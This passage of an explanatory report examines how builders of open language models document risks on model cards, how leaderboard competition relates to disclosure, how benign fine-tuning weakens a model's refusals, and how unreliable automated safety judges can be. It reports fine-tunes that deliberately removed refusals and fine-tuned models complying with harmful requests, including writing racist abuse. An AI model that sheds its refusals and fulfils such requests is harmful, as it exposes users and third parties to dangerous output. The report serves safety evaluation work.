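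I don't think this explains all of it, because the 2022 data also show a difference near the top, where 39% of the top 100 cards had a limitations section, compared with 22% of the top 1,000. The market may have changed since then. In 2026 the number of safety words on a card depended mainly on which company made the model, and Qwen, whose cards are sparse, made about a fifth of the top 500 models.

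*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 models that were at least six months old and had at least two likes. The most popular 10% had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code than the bottom 80%. These features help people run a model, but a long card can have no safety content. Of the 18 popular cards the researchers read, 12 had some text on intended use, limits or risks, though a single line about intended use would be enough to count.

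None of these comparisons shows that a better card causes more downloads, because a well-known company can afford good documentation and would attract users anyway. Liang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 fairly popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared these models' downloads over the next three weeks with those of similar models.

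Weekly downloads rose by 29% (confidence interval 11% to 47%) for the 16 models in the second batch, with no significant change in the comparison group. For the 26 models in the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That is possible, but it is also a convenient explanation. Because the experiment tested whole cards, it can't show whether the safety sections attracted any users. Builders who want more users have much better evidence for adding a code example than a list of failures.

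Each card in the experiment took about 40 minutes to write and came to roughly 600 words. The writer had a background in AI research, and a beginner would need longer, but even a team in a six-week hackathon could probably find the time. Lack of writing time is therefore a weaker excuse for an empty risk section than having nothing to report, since the 40 minutes did not include testing the models.

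### A complete card can still mislead

These studies measure whether a card has text on a topic. Finding out whether the text is true requires checking the builder's arithmetic or running the model. Scam Sentinel's card would do well in most of these counts because it has a limitations section, but its warning about "borderline messages" understates what the model missed in testing. A card that said only "We have not tested this model for safety" would do badly, but it would be honest and more useful than a page of stock warnings.

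Some builders use the safety note on a model card to report that they removed safeguards. Han and Takahashi hand-picked 19 fine-tunes of small and large base models for testing, and 11 had a safety note on the card. At least three of those notes described the removal of the model's refusals. Two other fine-tunes were trained on a dataset named "sft-harm-data", and neither had a safety note.

Their tests also show that choosing a model by its safety notes can mean picking the less safe one. Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO has a card that documents its training on content safety, but on five sets of harmful requests and similar attacks, it scored 14 points lower for safety than Meta's own chat version of the base model. Vikhr-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has no safety note, scored 6 points higher than Meta's version. The Aegis card may still be accurate. Meta's raw model, before any chat training,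 scored 17 points lower than the chat version, so if the builder started from the raw model, the safety training probably helped a little.

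## Whether higher-ranked models disclose fewer risks

Chakraborti and colleagues found that higher-scoring models on a large leaderboard were less likely to have risk text on their cards. This is the most direct evidence that competition makes builders less open about risks. The second and third premises of the case against contests predict this result, since builders who chase a score would have less reason to look for faults or write about them. But only about 69 of the 789 cards compared had any risk text, and some of the study's other results fit the rival explanation better.

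### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face started the leaderboard because its researchers could not reproduce other developers' published scores. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, some scores came without code, and many developers had picked the prompts that best suited their models. The leaderboard's staff ran every model on the same questions in the same order.

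The first edition ran from May 2023 to June 2024 and ranked models by their average score on six tests. The tests covered school science (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), knowledge of 57 subjects (MMLU), maths word problems (GSM8K) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). TruthfulQA was the closest to a safety test, but scores on it mostly follow a model's general ability.

A high rank brought attention rather than money. More than 2 million people visited the leaderboard in ten months. The scores were only a rough measure of ability, because the questions were public and some builders used training data that included GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions. A quirk in the GSM8K scoring also gave a zero to some wordy models that later did well on a harder maths test.

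In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its leaderboard with harder ones on knowledge, reasoning, maths and following instructions. None of the new tests measures truthfulness or safety. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that this second edition of the leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025 because its creators considered it obsolete. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models.

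The next day, burtenshaw announced on the site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several others. A small builder, who claimed to have made the top-ranked model of its type, replied angrily that the alternatives mostly ranked big providers' models and that independent builders now had nowhere to compete. This is only one complaint, but it shows that a rank can matter a great deal to a builder even when no prize is attached.

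### What the two regressions found

Chakraborti and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how one factor is related to a yes-or-no outcome while holding other factors fixed. Here the outcome was whether a model's card had text on risks, limitations or biases. The method works with odds, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If *p* is the chance that a card has risk text, the equation is

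log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is a factor, such as the size of the team. Raising a factor by one unit multiplies the odds by *e* to the power of its *b*.

The first regression covered 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. (The paper's abstract gives 7,902, apparently with two digits swapped.) About 7.9% of these models included text about risks, and the odds were 149% higher for models with a published evaluation. If that held across the whole sample, about 14% of the models with an evaluation would include such text, against 6% of those without one.

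The link between evaluation and risk text counts against a simple trade-off in which builders who spend time on tests have none left for describing risks. But it doesn't show that testing leads to disclosure, because a conscientious builder may fill in every section of the card. Models with a carbon footprint on the card had almost nine times the odds of having risk text. Builders can't learn whether a model gives dangerous answers by measuring its electricity use, so this result probably reflects a general habit of thorough documentation. The same habit could explain much of the link with evaluation.

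The second regression covered the 789 of these models that had entered the leaderboard's first edition. An increase in accuracy of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores were spread) was associated with 53.4% lower odds of having risk text. For a model with this group's average chance of having risk text, 8.7%, that would lower the chance to about 4.3%. The paper's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 71% for the fall in the odds, so the lower chance could be between 2.7% and 6.6%.

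### Sixty-nine cards and 24 factors

That interval is probably too narrow. The regression estimated the effects of 24 factors from about 69 cards with risk text, or roughly three cards per factor. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten. Statisticians disagree about the exact number, but logistic regression tends to exaggerate effects with so few cases.

Some of the other estimates can't be taken literally. Models tested at 4-bit precision, a heavily compressed format, had estimated odds about 67 million times lower than the comparison group. A regression usually produces a number like this when a group is small and none of its members has the outcome. Three more factors have estimates nearly as extreme. These estimates show how little data there was for so many factors, but they don't invalidate the accuracy result, which also held in a simpler version of the analysis.

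The 789 models are also only a ninth of the 7,173 complete submissions. Chakraborti and colleagues reasonably chose models with public training data because they wanted to study open-source AI in the strict sense. But builders who publish their data are more open than most, and their cards had risk text far more often than the 2.2% found across all usable models. Builders who kept their data secret may have been more competitive, so the link with accuracy could be stronger among them, though it could also be weaker.

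Researchers could fairly easily check whether higher-ranked models disclose fewer risks. The results of the first edition are still public in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, and researchers have already searched a copy of the site's model cards from July 2024. An analysis that dropped the requirement for public training data could use nearly all the submissions. If 2.2% to 8.7% of them had risk text, the analysis would have about 160 to 620 such cards instead of 69.

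### High scores for a model's size

The regression holds model size fixed, so the negative result for accuracy is about models that scored well for their size. Larger models tend to score higher, and Kearns, who analysed results from the second edition, describes size as the dominant predictor of performance. In the study of model cards, larger models were also more likely to have risk text.

The paper's tables don't give the raw share of high-ranked and low-ranked models with risk text, so the result doesn't show whether models at the top of the leaderboard had risk text less often than those at the bottom. The large models near the top may have offset the difference or even reversed it.

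Hugging Face's account of the leaderboard describes some top entries as experiments made through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning and merging (combining the weights of several models). Many of these models had few users. A builder who made one only to see how high it would score might reasonably think that nobody needed a list of its risks. In that case the leaderboard did affect the builder's priorities, but fewer people would be relying on the model card.

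The choice of base model could also produce the result. The regression doesn't include it, and builders often copy the risk section from the base model's card. If a new base model had high scores and a card with no risk section, its fine-tunes would also have high scores and no risk text, even if none of their builders cared about rank.

Two other comparisons do not fit well with the idea that competing makes builders less open. Leaderboard entries included risk text slightly more often than the wider sample (8.7% against 7.9%), although a gap that small could easily be chance. Builders who submitted a model more often were also more likely to document its risks, though this result missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that repeated submissions may be a sign of competitiveness, in which case these builders should have documented risks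 less often if the incentive explanation were right.

These data also count a pasted disclaimer as risk text, so a high-scoring builder who left it out would appear to disclose less in the regression, even though readers would lose little information. The data don't record whether the builder wrote the model card before or after seeing the score.

### Evidence that builders lack time and skill

The same regression includes several factors relevant to the rival explanation. This table applies each factor to a leaderboard entry with an 8.7% chance of having risk text. Every row except the last two increases the factor by one standard deviation.

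| Change | Odds multiplied by | New chance of risk text |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | 0.47 | 4.3% |
| Larger team | 2.88 | 22% |
| Larger model | 1.95 | 16% |
| More changes saved to the model's repository | 2.24 | 18% |
| More submissions of the same model | 1.37 | 12% |
| More models uploaded by the builder | 0.50 | 4.5% |
| The builder is a company | 0.19 | 1.7% |
| The card reports a carbon footprint | 10.7 | 50% |

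Team size had a larger effect than accuracy. This fits the rival explanation well, because individuals upload most models, and no one else had ever contributed to 86% of those models through the site's usual process.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work of writing a model card among a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone who understands how technology affects society, such as a lawyer or a sociologist. One person may fill several roles, but few hobbyists can do all three well.

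Respondents to a survey in Hugging Face's *User Studies* rated the section on bias, risks and limitations as the hardest or longest to write. This evidence is weak because only eight people responded, and only two of them were machine learning engineers. The others included a lawyer, an executive assistant and a research intern. In response, Hugging Face made its card-writing tool suggest text for the section. The suggestions help a beginner get started, but the builder still has to find out how the model fails.

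Some builders may not know which risks to look for. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that suggests risks for a model card, along with related incidents and ways to reduce the harm. Developers who helped design it said they usually concentrated on the technical parts of a card and often overlooked the risks. They found the suggestions enlightening, and in a later study the tool made people better at identifying risks. This is decent evidence that missing knowledge is part of the problem and that software can supply some of it.

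But lack of skill doesn't explain every row of the table. Builders who had uploaded more models were more experienced but less likely to document risks. They may have had less time for each card, which would still fit the rival explanation. Companies are harder to explain this way, since they presumably have more money and expertise than hobbyists. Yet with team size and the other factors held fixed, their models had 81% lower odds of having risk text. That estimate may rest on very few models, and the larger sample showed no clear difference for companies.

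### What builders say in interviews

In interviews with Tang and colleagues, developers attributed thin risk sections to a lack of training and a reluctance to advertise weaknesses. They also said that readers lacked interest. Two developers had worked on teams that documented ethical issues in detail, and neither recalled any useful response from users. One said that people thought the section was good but "don't find it necessary". Another developer's users preferred to ask questions on Discord, a chat service.

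A better risk section usually gets no visible response, so builders have little reason to learn how to test for risks, even when no contest is involved. This also makes leaderboard rewards look larger by comparison, because people visibly respond to a better score.

Some developers chose tests mainly for convenience. One said he would measure whatever was "easiest and most quantifiable". Another tested for bias with a standard set of faces because it was easy to run and other people used it, but he didn't test how often his model made things up, because he rarely saw companies report that. A standard test saves the builder from having to design one and also produces a score to compare with a rival's, so it is hard to tell whether these choices came from a lack of skill or the wish for a comparable score.

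The most informative interview is with a developer at a startup that makes both open models and models for paying customers. He said the paid models needed much more extensive evaluation to prove they worked in the situations customers cared about. For the open models, the company relied on standard tests and told users to check the rest themselves. The company's skills were presumably the same for both, so the difference came from what customers demanded and from knowing how they would use the model. He was talking about performance, though, and the company may not have tested either kind of model carefully for safety.

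Large developers show a similar pattern over time. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, graded 186 release reports on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (a detailed evaluation). Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release. Google's and Anthropic's reporting declined similarly. These companies could probably still run the tests.

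Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Someone from a non-profit blamed a shortage of research staff. The researchers warn that their interviews underrepresent small organisations, and none of this evidence is specifically about contests. The evidence makes it less plausible that small builders neglect safety only because they lack skills, but it doesn't show that prizes or rankings pull them away from it.

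### Separating rewards from skill

A researcher could test this using the leaderboard's closure, by comparing model cards from before and after it for builders who regularly submitted models before March 2025. Similar builders who never submitted would show how cards were changing anyway. If the ranking had discouraged risk text, the share of cards with such text should rise among former entrants relative to the other group. This rise would be hard to attribute to skill, since each builder's skill would stay roughly constant over a few months.

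This design's weakness is that other leaderboards stayed open. Builders may have moved to one of them, or kept using the same card template out of habit. If nothing changed after the closure, the researcher couldn't tell whether the ranking had never mattered or its influence had persisted in one of these ways.

An experiment in a hackathon could give a clearer answer. The organiser would randomly offer some teams rubric points for safety evidence, and separately offer some teams help, such as a ready-made test script and two hours with an experienced tester. This would create four groups, with one receiving neither. Compared with that group, the two explanations predict different results:

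| Main obstacle | Points only | Help only | Points and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little reward | Better evidence | Little change | Better evidence |
| Too little time or skill | Little change | Better evidence | Better evidence |
| Both at once | Little change | Little change | Better evidence |

Graders who don't know which group each team was in should judge whether the test supports the claim, because counting risk sections would reward teams for pasting in a disclaimer.

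Suppose 10% of teams would normally report a usable safety test, and the organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. The organiser would need about 200 teams with the points and 200 without. The organiser could also use the same 400 teams to measure the effect of help, by giving it to half of each group. Detecting an equally large effect that appears only when teams get both the points and the help would take about 1,600 teams, roughly the number of entries in the Gemma 4 Good Hackathon.

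Entrants would rightly object if judges scored direct rivals under different rules. The organiser could avoid this by randomly assigning teams at registration to two pools with equal prize money, and including safety points in only one pool's rubric. Each team would then compete only against others with the same rubric. Help would still give some teams in each pool an advantage, so the organiser could award prizes separately to teams with and without help.

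## When a fine-tune relies on its base model's safety tests

Fine-tuning often changes a base model's refusals, even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. A builder can repeat the base model's safety claims without spending time or money, but those claims may no longer hold for the fine-tuned model.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on two harmless, general-purpose datasets, and both models then gave more harmful answers, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

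### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

A chat model learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training, when its maker trains it on example refusals or rewards it for refusing. Each step of fine-tuning then adjusts the network to make the new example answers more likely, without checking whether the model still refuses to explain how to make explosives. If a builder's 5,000 examples are all helpful answers to chemistry questions, a change that makes the model more willing to answer anything will fit them well. Training only an adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged doesn't prevent this, because the output depends on both.

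Researchers have several explanations for why the effect is so strong. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists some, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response and depends on a small share of the weights. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting, and reports it in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on maths problems, sentiment labels and code. These explanations are compatible, but none of them lets a builder tell how much safety a particular fine-tune will lose.

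Fine-tuning can quickly weaken a model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes safety-trained models that complied with none of a test's harmful requests at first, but with more than 52% after training on 100 harmless examples. The researchers had picked the examples that conflicted least with the safety training, and 100 random examples did more damage. But this experiment updated all of the models' weights, while many small builders train only an adapter.

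Models that process sound have the same problem. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised compliance with harmful requests from under 10% to as much as 87%. The 87% figure is a worst case, because the researchers selected the recordings instead of sampling them at random.

### One recipe, two scores

Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, trained adapters for two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They used two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, each with 14,624 everyday instructions and answers and no safety-related questions. They trained each pairing of model and dataset five times with different random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of training) and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. With a follow-up experiment, they had 150 checkpoints.

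They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test, and an automated judge counted how many each model fulfilled. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than the base model.

The follow-up experiment tested whether the new data or the fine-tuning process caused the loss of safety. The team trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and the model lost much less safety. After one epoch on the Dolly questions, it was safer than before. The content or format of the new answers therefore seems to matter more than the fine-tuning process.

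The paper describes both base models as instruction-tuned but links to the raw versions, which have had no chat training. If the team used the raw versions as its baseline, part of the increase came from teaching the models to follow instructions of any kind, including harmful ones, rather than from a loss of refusals.

The study's other main finding is that safety scores are unstable. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one random seed and 82% with another, though the data, settings and test were the same. Scores also varied when the team tested a single model five times, and they varied more for fine-tunes than for base models. Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of 0.7, one fine-tune refused a request for racist abuse on one attempt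 and wrote the abuse on another.

This is a problem for a builder who tests only once. If the builder gets the 73%, the usual 95% confidence interval for 440 requests runs from about 69% to 77%, which excludes the 82% that the same recipe produced with a different seed. The interval is valid only for the model that the builder tested. If the builder corrects some training data next week and trains again, the old score becomes an inherited claim too, and the builder needs a new test.

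Small before-and-after comparisons are also weak evidence. If a base model fulfils 30% of 440 unsafe requests and the fine-tune fulfils 33%, the builder might report that safety was "essentially unchanged". But if the two tests are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 3-point improvement in safety to a 9-point decline.

A single run can also miss rare failures. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, it will probably refuse a single attempt, but someone who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. Testing at a temperature of zero makes the score more repeatable, but it doesn't help if the released app uses a higher temperature. For the Llama fine-tunes, average harmfulness was higher at 0.7 than at zero, while for Mistral there was no clear difference.

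### When the damage is larger

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety more when the builder's data resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers trained Llama 2 for chat and safety themselves. They chose safety examples that were as similar as possible to the later fine-tuning data, as different as possible, or random. To measure similarity, they compared the model's internal representations of the examples.

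With 5,000 safety examples, the smaller Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to about 7% of test requests before fine-tuning. Afterwards the shares were much higher:

| Safety training | After fine-tuning on Alpaca | After fine-tuning on chat summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar examples | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random examples | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar examples | 39.7% | 35.7% |
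| All 7,774 examples | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Similarity has a fairly small effect here. The gap between the most and least similar examples is 3 to 5 points, while fine-tuning itself added about 30 points or more. The percentages look like they come from 300 requests, and if so, a 5-point gap could easily be chance. The gap did go the same way in nearly all of the team's comparisons and reached 10.3 points for a larger Llama 2 model. But using more safety examples helped at least as much as choosing dissimilar ones.

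Small builders usually can't measure this similarity without the company's safety data, but the finding may still help them guess which projects are at higher risk. Training data for a chemistry tutoring model probably overlaps more with safety examples about dangerous chemicals than data for a recipe-writing model does, so the tutor's builder has more reason to retest. The main experiments used Llama 2, which is now an old model, and models with newer safety training may behave differently.

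### Fine-tunes that stay about as safe

A follow-up from the same Canadian laboratory was more reassuring. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for the chat versions of four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They used five tasks, such as school maths and science questions, with four settings for each, and tested safety with 1,840 unsafe requests.

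Safety generally fell in the first two epochs of fine-tuning and then recovered. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had started out fairly harmful became safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was more harmful on average. The final checkpoints were usually the most accurate, so a builder who chose by accuracy would probably have released one of them. But a builder who stopped after one epoch to save money might have released the model when it was least safe.

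The company that hosts a model can also make fine-tuned versions of it safer. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's website, the model became less harmful, apparently because OpenAI adds its own safety measures. Builders who download an open model don't get those measures.

Researchers trained all of these models for experiments. Han and Takahashi tested fine-tunes that other people had already published, which are closer to what small builders release. They warn that their sample is hand-picked, so its averages don't estimate the rate of safety loss on Hugging Face. The sample also includes a raw base model and some deliberately unsafe fine-tunes.

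An inherited claim can also fail simply because the builder started from a different model than the one tested. In the layer the researchers compared, the weights of Meta's raw Llama-3.2-1B differ from those of the chat version by 18.3%. Two of the fine-tunes, the Aegis content-safety model and a coding assistant, differ from the chat version by exactly the same amount, while the other Llama fine-tunes differ by less than 4%. The builders of those two almost certainly started from the raw model, so Meta's safety tests of the chat version would never have applied to their models, whatever the fine-tuning did.

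Without those two, the raw model and the deliberately unsafe ones, seven small fine-tunes remain. This table shows how many points each gained or lost against its chat version, on scales of 0 to 100 where higher is better:

| Fine-tune | Purpose | Resisting harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | General chat | +6 | −1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-APIGen-FC | Calling software tools | −1 | −1 |
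| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2 | +10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software tools | −6 | −2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software tools | +18 | −30 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Checking other models' output | 0 | −23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13 | −9 |

The average change in safety is less than half a point, but individual results range from a 13-point loss to an 18-point gain. The three tool-calling models moved by −6, −1 and +18 points, so a fine-tune's purpose wouldn't have predicted its result. The model that gained 18 points also began refusing far more harmless requests, which makes its gain less impressive.

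Han and Takahashi gave every model the same standing instructions, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. A builder whose app has no such instructions might get worse results. Even before fine-tuning, Meta's chat version scored 56 out of 100 for safety and Qwen's scored 64, so a fine-tune that kept all of its base model's safety would still often fail these tests.

### How far to trust an automated judge

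All of these scores depend on a program that labels answers as harmful or not. Few builders could read thousands of answers themselves, and searching for phrases like "I can't help" works badly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a simple phrase detector labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

A strong language model can do much better. The same paper used Claude as its judge and had a person label 185 answers without seeing Claude's labels. Their agreement on unsafe answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

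κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when unsafe answers are rare. Claude and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 95.2% of another 250 answers, but their kappa was only 0.67. Each flagged about 20 answers, so a program that labeled every answer safe would have agreed with either of them more than 90% of the time.

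Other automated judges have done much worse. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers agreed with an automated judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 answers it had flagged as harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The test was unusually hard because most of the answers came from attacks designed to get around refusals, and the researchers left out every answer the first judge had called safe, which removed most of the easy cases. A builder who tests with plain questions should expect fewer mistakes, but the study doesn't show how many fewer.

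Even a fairly good judge can distort a low failure rate. If a share *t* of the answers is really harmful, and the judge catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the reported rate is

*rt* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Suppose the chemistry tutor gives dangerous answers to 2% of harmful requests, and the judge catches 90% of the dangerous answers but also flags 3% of the safe ones. The builder would report a failure rate of about 4.7%, and most of the reported failures would be safe answers flagged by mistake.

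Fine-tuning also changes how a model writes, which can distort a comparison with its base model. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that a change of style alone could increase a judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose the base model and the fine-tune both comply with 20% of harmful requests, but the judge misses 5% of the base model's harmful answers and 29% of the fine-tune's. The builder would measure 19% for the base model and about 14% for the fine-tune, and would announce an improvement even though the true rates are the same.

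Automated judges can also mark harmless replies as unsafe. Some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a widely used judge from Meta, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. On ordinary text answers, Llama Guard's harmfulness scores didn't match the SORRY-Bench judge's counts of fulfilled requests, partly because the two measure different things. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, the SORRY-Bench judge counted one model's bland remark about the economy as fulfilling a request for political insults.

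Disagreement between judges also weakens the results for published fine-tunes. Han and Takahashi took the majority vote of three models, which all agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers. Three random votes on a two-way choice would all match 25% of the time. The researchers had no human labels to check the votes against and treat the sizes of their differences as only a rough guide. The 13-point loss and the 18-point gain may well be real, but the changes of one or two points mean very little.

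LLM judges may be least helpful for the kinds of advice that many hackathon projects give. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that the judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit violence. A team building a medical or financial assistant would need someone who knows the field to read some of the answers.

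### Models that rarely need to refuse

For some narrow uses, it matters little if fine-tuning weakens the base model's refusals. Scam Sentinel, for example, only has to return a risk level and some recommended actions in a fixed format. If the app discards everything else, a harmful paragraph from the model never reaches the user, and the builder's time is better spent reducing the number of scams the model misses. The same is true of a science-quiz model that can only answer with a letter.

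This defence covers the app but not necessarily the model. Anyone who downloads the model can run it in an ordinary chat window, where the fixed format no longer limits what it writes. The builder can address this honestly with one sentence on the model card saying that the team tested the model only as a scam filter. The chemistry tutor's builder can't do the same, because students will type whatever they like and read whatever the model writes.

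### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to mix some safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Hsiung and colleagues tried this with their most thoroughly safety-trained Llama 2 model, using safety examples for 3% of the data. When the model was fine-tuned on chat summaries, this cut harmful answers from 29.7% to 2.7%, with no loss in summary quality. With Alpaca, it cut them only from 32.3% to 21.7%, and the quality score dropped slightly, from 5.96 to 5.66 out of 10. For the 16,000 chat summaries, 3% is about 500 examples, which a small team could manage. But a team that has already finished training would have to retrain its model.

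Other repairs work on a finished model. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library that also runs before-and-after tests, describes patches that take seconds to apply but need a safety-trained reference model. Unlearning requires more training and a set of harmful examples for the model to forget. Steering changes the model's internal signals while it writes, without changing its weights. This protects people who use the builder's app but doesn't produce a repaired model for others to download.

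Han and Takahashi compared three quick repairs on eight Llama fine-tunes, including the raw model and the deliberately weakened one. These are the average changes in points:

| Repair | Resisting harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

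The last of these is the researchers' own method, a patch that takes a minute or two to compute on one graphics card once the prompts are ready. The same patch works on other fine-tunes of that base model. The comparison probably favours this method, because the researchers built the patch with other prompts from the same tests, while the two rivals used their makers' data. The measured safety gain sometimes became a loss when a single judge replaced the majority vote of three.

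The averages don't show that the patch lowered the overall score on three of the eight fine-tunes. That score combines safety, cyber misuse, harmless requests and ability. One of the three was Vikhr-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had been safer than Meta's chat version before the patch. The builder would therefore have to test the patched model again, including on the task it was made for.

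## How overclaims arise and how they are corrected

An inherited claim can be wrong because nobody tested the fine-tune. Many other overclaims begin with an actual test, but the score may be wrong, the comparison may be unfair, or someone may apply the result to a use the test didn't cover.

No study gives a rate of overclaiming among small builders, and the known cases are only the ones that somebody caught, so they can't show which kind of overclaim is most common. Suppose builders publish 20 false claims about ability and 20 about safety, and outsiders catch ten of the ability claims but only one of the safety claims. False ability claims would then appear ten times as common as false safety claims, although builders made both equally often.

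### A score that nobody could reproduce

On 5 September 2024, the head of HyperWrite, a startup that makes a writing assistant, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tune of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. He described it as "the world's top open-source model". The training was meant to make it find and correct mistakes in its first answer before replying. According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), he said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several standard tests and planned to release a larger version the following week.

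Other people began running the same tests almost immediately. A timeline by VentureBeat (2024) dates the first failed attempts to reproduce the scores to 6–9 September. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found that Reflection 70B scored lower than the Llama model it supposedly improved on.

HyperWrite's head blamed a faulty upload to Hugging Face and gave a few testers access to a private copy. Artificial Analysis got better results from that copy but couldn't confirm which model it was testing. HyperWrite then uploaded new weights, which did worse than the private copy. Users also found signs that the online version sometimes passed their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 10 September HyperWrite's head apologised and said he had got ahead of himself. The startup Glaive had supplied the training data and the benchmark scores, and its founder admitted that he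 had not been able to reproduce the scores.

Glaive published a post-mortem nearly a month after the launch, along with the weights, the training data and the test code. It blamed a bug in the code, which had mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated some scores. A later article by VentureBeat (2024) lists the old and new results:

| Test | What it measures | Announced | Corrected |
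|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | Competition maths | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.13% | 87.63% |

The model got about six times as many GSM8K questions wrong as Glaive had first reported, though the change in score looks small. Its MATH score fell by almost 9 points.

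The post-mortem is good evidence that the announced maths scores were too high, since Glaive had no other reason to lower them. It is weaker evidence about what happened in September, because the corrected scores also came from Glaive and don't explain why outside testers had found the model worse than plain Llama. Glaive denied using Claude, but one critic pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that fitted the company's account.

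The main purpose of the announcement was to claim first place among open models, so the builders were after the same kind of attention that a leaderboard provides, although there was no prize and no organiser had set a deadline. The claim was about ability, not safety. HyperWrite's head had also invested in Glaive and did not mention the investment at the launch. Glaive's founder later wrote, "We shouldn't have launched without testing", and said they had not checked that people could download and run the model.

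### Improvements that shrink in a fair comparison

A claimed improvement depends on two scores, and either can be wrong. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested a number of small maths models under the same conditions. One family, Open-RS, consists of three fine-tunes of a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model. Its builders had used reinforcement learning and reported gains of 10–15% on several sets of competition problems. DeepScaleR is another builder's fine-tune of the same base model. These are the retested scores, in per cent:

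| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 52.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 | 53.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 73.0 | 53.7 |
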